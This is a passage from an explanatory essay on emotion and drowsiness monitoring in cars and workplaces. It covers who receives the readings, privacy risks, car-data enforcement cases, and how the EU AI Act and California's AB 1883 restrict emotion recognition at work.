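Even a well-informed vote can leave unprotected the drivers whom the system treats worst. If a camera misreads 60 of a company's 500 drivers because of their glasses, all 60 could vote against it and still lose 440 to 60. An agreement should exempt drivers whom the system repeatedly misreads. It should also specify each sensor, what the software infers from it, and who may act on an alert. An expiry date would let the union withdraw its consent after a year or two, which is much easier for a union than for a driver acting alone.

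Couriers who work alone often have no union to negotiate for them, and car passengers never do, so protection for both groups depends mostly on what legislators require of the companies that build and use these systems.

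## Who sees the readings and what else they are used for

A passenger who never agreed to a mood sensor probably doesn't know where its readings go. Some are deleted within a minute and never leave the car. Others are sent to a vendor, manager or insurer, who may use them for something unrelated to the sensor's original purpose.

### Why a guess about a feeling is private

Software that scores a customer service agent's voice gives his employer a claim about feelings he may have told nobody about, whereas his emails show only what he chose to write. He can decline to tell his manager whether he is upset, but he can't serve customers without using his voice or decide to stop sweating. In a 2023 study of emotion AI at work, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi call what he stands to lose "emotional privacy".

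Readings of emotion and drowsiness can also suggest illness. A voice that stays flat for weeks may be a sign of depression, and a driver whose eyelids droop every afternoon may have a sleep disorder or a new baby, or may be taking medicine that makes her drowsy. Biometric Update's *Volvo developing driver cameras to monitor behaviour and biometrics* reports that, while Volvo was still developing its cabin cameras, one of its executives told a car magazine that such cameras could determine a driver's glucose levels from the pupils and that the car could then call a relative or a hospital. The claim about glucose deserves scepticism, but it shows that at least one carmaker already saw the cabin camera as a possible health monitor.

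A wrong reading can do as much damage as a right one if people believe it, and the office workers in the study by Kaur and colleagues believed most of theirs. Suppose a system wrongly labels an agent "hostile" on 12 calls, and his supervisor passes him over for promotion because of it. This seems unfair to him, and it also reduces his privacy, even though the reading revealed no secret. He can hardly correct the record without explaining how he really felt, perhaps that he was frightened of losing his job.

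### Whether accuracy makes it worse

Better software would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also reveal more about employees. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 staff, 100 are burnt out. One tool flags half the staff at random. Another flags 95% of the burnt-out staff and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Random tool | Accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt-out staff flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Other staff flagged | 450 | 45 |
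| Chance that a flagged person is burnt out | 10% | 68% |

Of the staff flagged by the random tool, 10% are burnt out, the same share as among all staff. Its flags reveal nobody's condition, but a manager who didn't understand this would misjudge 450 people. The accurate tool wrongly flags only 45 people, but it also correctly identifies 95 others, who lose the choice of whether to tell their employer. Accuracy therefore strengthens the case for a tool only if the person who sees the result has a good reason to know it.

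When drowsiness alarms send clips to a reviewer, greater accuracy mostly protects privacy. The example detector in the discussion of precision raised 4,920 false alerts per 100,000 moments of driving, and each could send a reviewer a video of a driver who was wide awake. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the false alerts to 984. Drivers would also want the alarm to detect when they are nodding off.

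### In a private car

The cameras now compulsory in new EU cars are subject to strict data rules. The regulation that the European Parliament and Council passed in 2019 allows drowsiness and distraction warning systems to keep only the data they need. No third party may have access to the data "at any time", and carmakers must design the systems so that the data are "immediately deleted after processing". The technical rules for distraction warnings, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), allow the system to work out where the driver's face is pointing but forbid it to identify the driver.

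A carmaker can meet these terms fairly easily. To calculate PERCLOS over a minute, the software has to keep a minute of eye measurements, but it can discard each video frame as soon as it has measured the eyes.

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "closed loop" or "third party". The same article also requires event data recorders, which store details such as speed and braking around the time of a crash, to operate as closed loops, yet national authorities can obtain their data for accident research. A closed loop therefore doesn't by itself mean that no data leaves the car. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data on a company's instructions isn't a third party. If the term means the same here, the ban on third-party access might not stop a carmaker from using a cloud supplier, though the duty to delete the data would still apply.

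Carscoops relays a report, originally from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, that Volvo admitted processing live driver-monitoring data on secure external servers. Carscoops considers this contrary to the closed-loop rule. The story is third-hand and doesn't establish whether Volvo was sending video, a few numbers or data from a separate feature. Sending video from the compulsory system would be hard to reconcile with the regulation.

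It is also unclear how anyone would find out if the rule were broken. Reason notes that it is uncertain how the rule would be enforced, and Carscoops reports privacy advocates' complaint that regulators have set up no independent audits. An auditor could check part of the rule from outside the car by recording how much data the car transmits while a driver repeatedly sets off the warnings. Even if the data were encrypted, a video stream would be much larger than an occasional status message.

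The biggest gap concerns optional features, because the data clause covers the two warning systems and not the camera itself. If a carmaker used the same camera for an assistant that plays calming music when the driver looks tense, the clause would require the warning system to delete its data at once but would not require the assistant to do so. The distraction rules also let carmakers add other inputs to the warnings, such as signs of a wandering mind. The clause would therefore cover an estimate of the driver's stress if the car used it to time a distraction warning, but not if the car used it to choose music.

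| System | What it records | Who may see the data under EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness and distraction warnings | Eyes, gaze or steering | No third party |
| Optional mood or comfort feature | Face, voice or pulse | No specific limit in the vehicle regulation; the GDPR applies |
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar details around a crash | National authorities, for accident research, with nothing that identifies the car or its owner |
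| Connected services such as navigation | Location and driving style | No specific limit in the vehicle regulation; the GDPR applies |

The GDPR offers some protection here. For example, it generally stops a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament, *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*, EDPB chair Talus (2025) wrote that organisations using in-car cameras should assess their legal role and the risks, and be open with the people they record. She added that differing national requirements make full consistency harder. A carmaker has to assess its own case under the GDPR, whereas the clause on warning systems leaves it little discretion.

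The Dutch intelligence service AIVD warns in *Digitale dreigingen in slimme voertuigen* (2026) that modern cars collect a lot of data about their occupants and surroundings, and that foreign states may want these data and be able to obtain them. Its advice is mainly for officials and businesspeople who handle sensitive information. For them, a recorded back-seat conversation would probably be a greater risk than a mood score, but a carmaker that keeps cabin audio to infer moods would have both the recordings and the scores.

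### In a fleet vehicle

The data clause also covers the warning systems in new lorries and buses, but not a separate camera that an employer installs. A lorry driver could therefore have two cameras pointed at him, one whose data his employer is never allowed to see and another that sends clips to the office.

The second camera's clips can reach many people. At the Australian freight company, the camera maker's staff, the dispatchers and the people who adjusted the rosters all relied on the camera data. They each used it for safety, but an insurer setting the company's premium would be interested in the same record, and after a crash, a lawyer for an injured cyclist would ask for it.

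False alerts become more serious when the records are passed on. If only 21% of a detector's alerts are correct, a driver with 100 logged "drowsiness events" was probably not drowsy in about 79 of them. A reviewer who watched the clips would know this, but an insurer who received only the total might not. A clip can also help a driver, for instance by showing that he was looking at the road when another car swerved into him.

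The company's interests affect which records it keeps. A log that shows repeated drowsiness and no response could be evidence that managers knew about the danger, so they have a reason to delete it early. They also have a reason to keep clips that suggest the driver was at fault. A fixed deletion date, with an exception for any clip in dispute, would stop them from choosing case by case.

People who borrow a vehicle may know even less than its regular drivers. TechSpot's *Woman discovers a hidden AI camera in her rental car recording her* (2026) describes a customer who found that a dashboard camera in her rented Audi was filming her and giving spoken reminders about her driving. A rental firm has an understandable interest in how people treat its cars, but it could protect much of that interest by telling customers about the camera before they pay.

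### What companies have done with car data

In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars among themselves. Many of the recordings showed the world outside the car, so this wasn't a leak of emotion data, but cabin video carries the same risk. Encryption and passwords keep strangers out, but they do little to stop staff with authorized access from sharing clips for amusement.

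The largest American case concerns data on how and where people drove. In a complaint announced in January 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that General Motors used a misleading sign-up process for OnStar, its connected-car service, and for a feature called Smart Driver. It also alleged that GM sold customers' precise location and driving data without their consent. According to the FTC, one customer complained to the company about now paying more for insurance and said, "They said nothing about reporting it to a third party."

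The FTC finalized its order against GM on 14 January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*. The order bars GM from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and, with some exceptions, requires drivers' express consent before GM collects, uses or shares their data. In late October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle a lawsuit by 35 state attorneys general (Moon, 2026, *General Motors agrees to pay $220 million*). Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers affected at nearly 10.3 million and describes data brokers passing the information on to insurers. The payment, about $21 per driver, goes to the states.

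GM collected driving data for one service, brokers bought the data, and insurers used them, so a market for such data exists. GM was not selling moods or cabin video, but a drowsiness score would interest an insurer at least as much as a record of someone's driving, and a car could send it over the same connection.

Insurers can also get driving data directly from drivers. The FTC told people who commented on the order that GM drivers may still send their data to their insurers, through a phone app or a device in the car, in return for a discount. This is better than a hidden sale because the driver knows who is getting the data and why. But if most drivers accepted, an insurer might start to treat the few who refused as bad risks.

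### The bank that analysed callers' voices

The best-known European decision on emotion recognition at work concerns Budapest Bank, which used AI to infer emotions from the voices of its customers and staff. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that this breached several of the GDPR's main principles and fined the bank. According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the authority also ordered the bank to change its practices and stop analysing emotions when it analysed voices.

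The order concerned the inference of emotion, so the bank could apparently go on recording calls and analysing them in other ways. This seems the right distinction, because a bank may need a recording to settle what a customer agreed to, but it doesn't need a score for how angry she sounded to do that. A caller told that she is being recorded for training purposes would also have no reason to expect such a score.

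The authority wanted the bank to consider employees separately from customers when weighing its legitimate interests against theirs, because employees' subordinate position makes them vulnerable. The software scores agents on every call, and an agent who objects has to find another job, while an annoyed customer can move to another bank.

The authority didn't classify the voice data as specially protected biometric data under the GDPR, because that category covers data used to identify a particular person and the bank already knew who its agents were. The authority treated the scores as ordinary but high-risk personal data. An employer could therefore face weaker formal limits on scoring its staff's anger than on using a fingerprint lock at the office door, although most people would find the scoring more intrusive.

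### Working under a score

Many jobs already require emotional labour, the work of managing one's feelings or how they appear. A call-centre agent whose father has just died may have to sound cheerful for eight hours. His colleagues would probably forgive a flat voice that week, and a supervisor who listened to a few calls might not notice. But when software scores every call, he is observed on all of them and has no chance to stop pretending.

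Roemmich and her co-authors argue that emotion AI can enforce employers' demands for emotional labour, and that workers may perform more of it to keep their real feelings private. A call-centre agent's best protection against software that detects sadness is therefore to act happy, which is tiring and makes the data less accurate. Sum and colleagues cite earlier studies in which call-centre workers gamed simpler measures by leaving lines open after a customer had hung up, or by pretending to talk on the phone. Faking a cheerful voice is similar, but the worker has to keep it up all day.

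Kawakami and colleagues showed four illustrated scenarios of wellbeing sensors at work to 33 people, including people who decide whether companies adopt such tools, people who build them and workers who would be monitored. Participants worried that managers would use the tools for purposes that ignored or damaged workers' wellbeing. Because they were responding to imagined products, their worries are evidence of distrust but not of actual misuse. Distrust alone can still make a wellbeing tool fail, because workers who fear that their managers will see signs of a bad week may stop wearing the sensor.

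It is harder to establish whether monitoring itself causes stress. In the Reddit posts studied by Sum and colleagues, workers described significant stress, lower productivity, a greater risk of discipline, and growing suspicion between managers and staff. But the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "spy" and "micromanage", and left out those with fewer comments than typical. Of the 200 posts they analysed, 78 came from two forums with a political slant, one of them called antiwork. People who don't mind being monitored also rarely write about it. The posts are good evidence that monitoring distresses some workers and of how it does so, but they don't establish how common or severe the distress is.

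A company could learn more about the software's effect on staff by introducing it office by office in random order, then comparing sick leave and confidential survey results between offices that have it and those that don't yet. It couldn't rely on a stress monitor's own readings. If wearing the device makes people anxious, their scores will rise after the launch, and a manager might take the rise as proof that staff needed the device.

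Managers may be under the same pressure. Sum and colleagues cite a study of teachers who monitored their students with software while supervisors and parents monitored the teachers. Because the students' data also reflected on the teachers, they chose which parts to highlight or leave out. A call-centre supervisor whose bonus depended on her team's average happiness score would have a similar reason to press her agents to sound happy.

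### What technical protections can do

Engineers can remove some risks by processing data on the device, deleting it quickly, and training models without collecting everyone's recordings in one place.

With on-device processing, the car or headset analyses the video or voice itself and sends out either nothing or only the result. The vendor therefore has no recordings for hackers to steal or staff to share, but on-device processing doesn't determine who receives any result that is sent.

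Once a recording is deleted, nobody can leak it, sell it or demand it in court. But deleting the recording while keeping the score leaves a company driver worse off, because he needs the recording to dispute an alert. A company that acts on an alert should keep the recording until the time for an appeal has passed, give the driver a copy, and then delete both the recording and the alert. If the alert only sounds a buzzer, the company needn't keep either.

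Federated learning deals with training. A model usually improves by learning from many people's recordings, which normally means copying them to a central computer. In federated learning, each device trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the changed model. The server averages these copies, giving more weight to devices with more data, and returns the average to every device:

$$w = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{m_n}{M}\, w_n$$

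Here $w_n$ is the model from device $n$, $m_n$ is the number of examples it learned from, and $M$ is the total number of examples. Suppose three cars have 100, 300 and 600 examples and, after training, one of the model's internal numbers is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The server receives these numbers, but no pictures of anyone, and calculates the new shared value as 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

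A team at the University of Stuttgart built such a system to recognise drivers' emotions (Gül, Nadig and colleagues, 2025, *FedMultiEmo*). The prototype used three Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers), each with a camera, a fitness watch and a skin conductance sensor. They sent only model updates over the wireless network to a laptop that acted as the server. The model got 77% of its test cases right from faces, 74% from body signals and 87% when it combined them, which matched or beat training on pooled data. Federated training took about three times as long.

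The result suggests that protecting privacy during training need not reduce accuracy much. But the 87% is weak evidence of how well the system would work on drivers, because the training faces came from a public collection labelled by crowd workers and the body signals came from volunteers watching video clips in a laboratory. The study also used only three devices, far fewer than a carmaker would have. With so few, the server can easily examine each device's update, and other researchers have reconstructed training images from such updates. Adding random noise to the updates, or letting the server see only the sum of many devices' updates, reduces this risk.

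Even if the training data is perfectly protected, the finished model still infers an emotion in every car. Suppose a fleet uses all of these measures, so the video stays in the cab, the software deletes it within a second, and no driver's face ever reaches the vendor. The dispatcher's screen can still show that driver 14 is angry. These measures protect drivers from outsiders and the vendor, but not from the employer, because the system is designed to show the employer the result.

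Only limits on the readings themselves can protect a worker from an employer. The software could show readings to the driver alone, or give managers only averages for groups too large to single anyone out. The company could sign an agreement that a union can enforce, promising never to use readings in decisions about pay or discipline. The law can also set limits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, employers can't use data they collect under the act's safety exception for any other purpose. The Hungarian authority's order to Budapest Bank went further than any of these, because if the bank doesn't calculate its agents' emotions at all, its supervisors have no scores to misuse.

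## What the law counts as emotion, workplace and safety

Hungary's order stopped one bank from scoring its agents' emotions. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has made the practice illegal at work and in education throughout the EU, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is in Article 5(1)(f), and it applies when four conditions hold together:

1. Somebody sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
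2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. The person is at work or in education.
4. The system isn't intended for medical or safety reasons.

Because selling is enough, a vendor that markets anger scoring to call centres can break the law before any customer has switched it on.

The act defines most of these terms loosely. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) supply much of the missing detail through examples. They are the best available guide to the ban, but they aren't binding. The Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

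The two main reasons for the ban in Recital 44 of the act are doubt about the science and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. That imbalance explains why the ban protects a call-centre agent but not the customer she is talking to.

### Emotions and physical states

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Recital 18 gives examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The Commission interprets the term broadly, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

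Recital 18 excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue", and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture. In one of the Commission's examples, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but using software that inferred they were happy would be emotion recognition.

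Whether a use is legal therefore depends on what the software infers, and the same recording can support both a legal inference and an illegal one. For example, call-centre software can legally infer from an agent's voice that he is tired and show him a coffee cup, but it cannot legally use the same audio to tell his supervisor that he is angry.

The boundary is much less clear for stress, which appears in neither of the recital's lists. The Commission bars employers from monitoring stress generally, which puts stress on the emotional side. But one of its examples describes "measuring anxiety based on measured stress levels", which suggests that stress is a bodily reading and anxiety the emotion inferred from it. A wristband maker could use that wording to argue that its product reports only how activated the body is. That would accurately describe what the sensors measure, but the argument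 would be less convincing if the app showed managers a red face beside the name of anyone with a high score.

Burnout is even harder to classify, because exhaustion is one of its main symptoms. The Commission considers software that detects burnout at work illegal. A hospital could apparently use a camera to warn a nurse that she is too tired to drive home tonight, but it would have a much weaker legal case if the software used six months of such warnings to label her burnt out.

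Distraction isn't in the recital either. The closest guidance concerns students. A university may track where candidates look during an online exam but may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. By analogy, a camera that detects a driver looking at her lap is outside the ban. A system that inferred from her expression that she was bored would probably need the safety exception.

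### Typed words and the way of typing

Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that "infer emotions" without mentioning biometric data. The Commission takes the biometric requirement from Article 3(39) so that the ban matches the act's other rules on emotion recognition. As a result, the ban covers software that infers frustration from the rhythm of an employee's typing but not from the words she types. Tools that score the mood of staff messages on Slack are also outside the ban, though the GDPR still applies to them.

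This distinction has some merit, because employees choose their words but have less control over their voice or pulse. But the imbalance of power is the same in both cases, and a manager who reads "Priya: 82% negative" is unlikely to care which signal produced the score. The ban also doesn't use the term "emotion recognition systems", which appears elsewhere in the act, and a court might decide that legislators left it out deliberately.

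The AI Act and the GDPR also define biometric data differently. The AI Act drops the GDPR's requirement that the data can identify a person, so it covers voice data like Budapest Bank's, which the Hungarian authority left outside the GDPR's special protection. The difference matters most for systems that the AI Act permits, because an employer that lawfully infers emotion from voices for safety might face only the GDPR's ordinary rules, even though the AI Act treats the practice as risky enough to ban elsewhere at work.

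### Where work happens and whose safety counts

The Commission defines a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation, including offices, warehouses, shops, open-air sites and cars. The ban applies regardless of employment status, so it protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and people on probation, as well as job applicants. A self-employed courier in her own van has the same protection as a permanently employed lorry driver.

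The Commission says the exception should be read narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop can't use it to justify inferring its cashiers' emotions to prevent theft or fraud. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Monitoring staff wellbeing, motivation or job satisfaction doesn't qualify for the exception.

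An employer may measure stress or poor concentration only where either would create a specific danger, for example when someone operates dangerous machinery or handles dangerous chemicals. The employer must show an objective need, check whether a less intrusive method would work, and use the system no more than is strictly necessary, with limits on how long it runs and whom it covers. It can't use the data for any other purpose, such as assessing performance. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand.

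A footnote to these conditions requires employers to consult workers or their representatives and says that such systems also need consent under data protection law. The EDPB considers that employees can rarely consent freely, so a strict reading of the footnote would make the exception almost unusable. A more plausible reading is that the employer needs a valid legal basis under the GDPR, which need not be consent.

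### Seven cases

The table applies this reading to systems of the kinds already described.

| System | Does it infer emotion from the body, face or voice? | Is it at work? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness camera in a lorry | No, fatigue is a physical state | Yes | Outside the ban |
| Anger detector in the same lorry | Yes | Yes | Illegal unless the employer can prove a safety need |
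| Stress wristband for a train driver | Probably | Yes | Illegal as general monitoring; possibly lawful for a specific danger |
| Anger score for a call-centre agent | Yes | Yes | Illegal |
| Anger score for that agent's customer | Yes | The customer isn't | Outside the ban |
| Training tool hidden from HR | Yes | Yes | Lawful according to the Commission; the act has no such exception |
| Mood assistant in a commuter's own car | Yes | No | Outside the ban |

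The freight company with the anger detector has the best-sounding safety argument, because an enraged driver in a 40-tonne lorry might kill someone. But it would still have to show that the detector is necessary. Strong emotion is so rare at the wheel that nearly all of the detector's alerts would probably be false. The company could instead measure speeding and tailgating, which are dangerous whatever the driver feels and can be detected without inferring his emotions. No trial has shown that calming interventions make angry drivers safer, so the company would probably be unable to prove that the detector is necessary.

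The railway has a better argument because a train is plainly dangerous machinery and the company could limit the wristband to hours when the driver is in the cab. But coffee, heat or good news can also raise a stress score, so the railway would need evidence that high scores precede mistakes. Many trains already have devices that apply the brakes when a driver stops responding, which reduce some of the same danger less intrusively. Giving the wristbands to ticket-office staff as well would be illegal general monitoring.

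The Commission allows call centres to infer customers' anger, for instance to help agents cope with difficult calls. But the customer and the agent are on the same line, so the software would have to separate their voices reliably, and the company would have to make sure it didn't score the agent. Customer scores can also be used to judge agents. If a supervisor ranks agents by how angry their customers are at the end of a call, an agent who handles complaints will come near the bottom. The ban doesn't prevent this, since the software infers only the customers' emotions.

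The training tool is lawful only under the Commission's guidelines, which let a call centre use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if HR staff don't see the results and the results can't affect her assessment, her promotion or anything else in the working relationship. Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training. The allowance fits the act's purpose, because a score that no one with power over the agent can see adds little to the imbalance of power between agent and employer. But a court that followed the article's wording could reject the allowance, and a company that had relied on the guidelines would then have been breaking the law all along.

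Keeping training separate from assessment is also difficult. A supervisor may notice which agents the software has told to repeat a module, or ask them how it went. A tool that deletes its scores after each session and sends no completion report would be easier to defend.

The commuter's case becomes less clear when she drives to see a client, because her car is then arguably a workplace and the assistant that picks calming music for her is inferring a worker's emotions. Applying the ban to her would make little sense if nobody else receives those inferences, but the text doesn't clearly exempt her. A taxi driver in the same model of car would be at work all day. Carmakers could avoid most of the problem by leaving the feature out of cars they sell to fleets and taxi firms, and by never sending the results to an employer.

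### Is the safety exception too wide or too narrow?

The safety exception may be too wide, partly because it depends on a system's intended purpose, which the vendor states. A company could market an anger detector for warehouses as a safety product because warehouses have forklifts. The limits that would prevent this, such as strict necessity and the ban on reusing the data, come mainly from non-binding guidelines. The GDPR supports some of them, but less specifically.

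The more serious objection is that the exception requires no evidence that a system prevents accidents. The Commission only suggests a written expert opinion as a safeguard, and an employer might get one from the vendor's own consultant. The monitoring could also do harm, since the guidelines point to a risk that continuous monitoring through wearables increases stress at work. Requiring field tests of any such system and publication of the results would answer most of this objection, but it would delay a product that worked.

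Others could reasonably think the medical and safety exception too narrow. A nurse who worries about burnout might want her hospital to pay for a monitor that only she can read. But the ban has no exception for workers who consent, and the Commission excludes wellbeing tools from the medical and safety exception. The Commission does allow an agent to practise with software that scores her anger, as long as HR never sees the result. It isn't obvious why the nurse can't have a private stress score on the same terms.

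The narrow exception probably does workers little harm at present. The skin conductance rings in the Finnish study didn't reliably distinguish people who probably had burnout from healthy colleagues, and a nurse can still buy a watch for herself. If researchers developed a monitor that gave early and accurate warning of burnout, the case for letting employers fund it without seeing the readings would be much stronger.

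### High-risk duties and their dates

The AI Act classes all emotion recognition it does not ban as high-risk, whether an employer uses it under the safety exception or a company uses it on customers. High-risk systems must meet standards including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover smartwatch software that uses heart rate to detect feelings.

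Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). High-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028 (Hogan Lovells, *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, 2026).

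For almost three years after the ban began in February 2025, a railway that lawfully monitors its drivers' stress therefore doesn't have to meet the act's accuracy and oversight standards. Those standards would do the most to address the complaint that the exception requires no evidence.

According to the law firm COBALT (2026), the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, although other rules were delayed. Under Article 50(3), a company that uses emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, so a bank that scores its customers' anger now has to tell them.

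Drowsiness cameras don't count as emotion recognition, so they aren't high-risk on that ground. They could still be high-risk under a separate category for AI that manages workers. The European Commission interprets that category in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. Hogan Lovells reports that the draft excludes systems used only for safety from the category, provided that the employer doesn't also use them to monitor or evaluate staff.

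A fleet could easily cross that line. Cameras that only sound a buzzer are outside the category, but they are probably inside it if the company also ranks drivers by their number of alerts and cuts the shifts of those at the bottom. Under the draft, a provider couldn't avoid high-risk status just by adding a human reviewer. The Australian freight company used camera data to counsel drivers and change their rosters. A European fleet that did the same could face these duties from December 2027, even if its purpose was safety.

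National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The Budapest Bank decision rested on the GDPR and came about three years before the ban applied, so it gives little guidance on how an authority would interpret the safety exception.

### California's AB 1883

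California has passed a similar ban, AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The text gives no starting date (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). California laws without one generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so this one should apply from 1 January 2027.

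The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data. It defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, excluding anything inferred from "nonneural information". The term "employer" includes government bodies and companies that use workers supplied by a labour contractor.

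| | EU ban | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion inferred from written messages | Not covered, on the Commission's reading | Covered |
| Job applicants | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Brain signals with no emotion inferred | Not covered | Covered |
| Medical exception | Yes | No |
| Safety exception | Yes, which the Commission reads narrowly | Unclear |
| Private training | Allowed by the guidelines | No stated allowance |
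| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation |

California's definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications, so the law covers mood scores based on Slack messages, which the EU ban does not. This seems an improvement, since a manager can misuse a score from messages as easily as one from a voice.

The penalties are much weaker. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If each monitored agent counted as one, a call centre with 200 agents would owe at most $100,000, which a large company might accept. Courts can also order an employer to stop and can award punitive damages. But only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case, because legislators removed a provision that would have let employees sue, as drivers can in Illinois.

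### Are drowsiness and stress monitors legal in California?

The clearest exemption in AB 1883 covers work on aircraft, national security, the military, space or defence, and applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or contract. It would not cover an ordinary freight company or hospital.

But another clause, Section 1581(b), is much vaguer. Under it, the law doesn't prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. On a broad reading, employers may infer emotions as long as the purpose is safety. The trade publication HR Dive read the bill roughly that way before Newsom signed it, reporting that the law would permit such tools to ensure safety. On a narrow reading, the final condition applies to safety tools too, so the clause only confirms that employers may keep using cameras and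 other equipment that don't infer emotions or collect neural data.

The bill's history supports both readings. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that allowed safety tools only if their AI didn't infer emotional states. Legislators dropped that explicit condition, which favours the broad reading. But one official summary described an exemption for tools used "to ensure safety" alongside the federal one, and the final summary mentions only the federal one, which favours the narrow reading. The narrow reading also makes more sense, because the broad one would let any employer with a forklift install AI that detects anger. A court will probably have to decide.

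The answer matters more for some monitors than for others:

- **Eyelid camera.** This is probably legal on either reading. The law doesn't define "emotional state" or exclude fatigue as the EU does, but few people would call sleepiness an emotion, and a camera doesn't measure the nervous system.
- **Headband that detects drowsiness from brain waves.** This collects neural data even if it never infers an emotion, so it is legal only on the broad reading. In the EU it would be outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state.
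- **Stress wristband.** Heart rate and sweat probably aren't neural data, because nerve activity has to be inferred from them. The result then depends on whether stress is an emotional state, which the law doesn't settle.

Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), a note from a human resources consultancy, describes the law as targeting technology that measures whether employees are "concentrating, tired, or stressed". The law's text doesn't go that far. A company that removed its eyelid cameras because of this summary might make its drivers less safe when the law didn't require it to remove them.

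SB 947, another law that Newsom signed, gives some protection to drivers whom a drowsiness camera misjudges. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* it applies from 1 July 2027. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and notify the worker. A fleet could therefore keep its cameras but couldn't dismiss a driver solely because of how many alerts they recorded.

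### Stricter rules for some European workers

EU countries may protect workers more than the AI Act does. In the Commission's example, a country could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Collective agreements can also be stricter, so a union could use one to close gaps in the safety exception, for instance by requiring independent tests before a company installs a system.

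The platform work directive (Directive 2024/2831) covers people who find work through apps, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. EU countries had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The Commission interprets the AI Act's ban as covering only biometric data, but this rule also covers other personal data, so a platform can't use such systems to infer a courier's mood from her messages to customer support.
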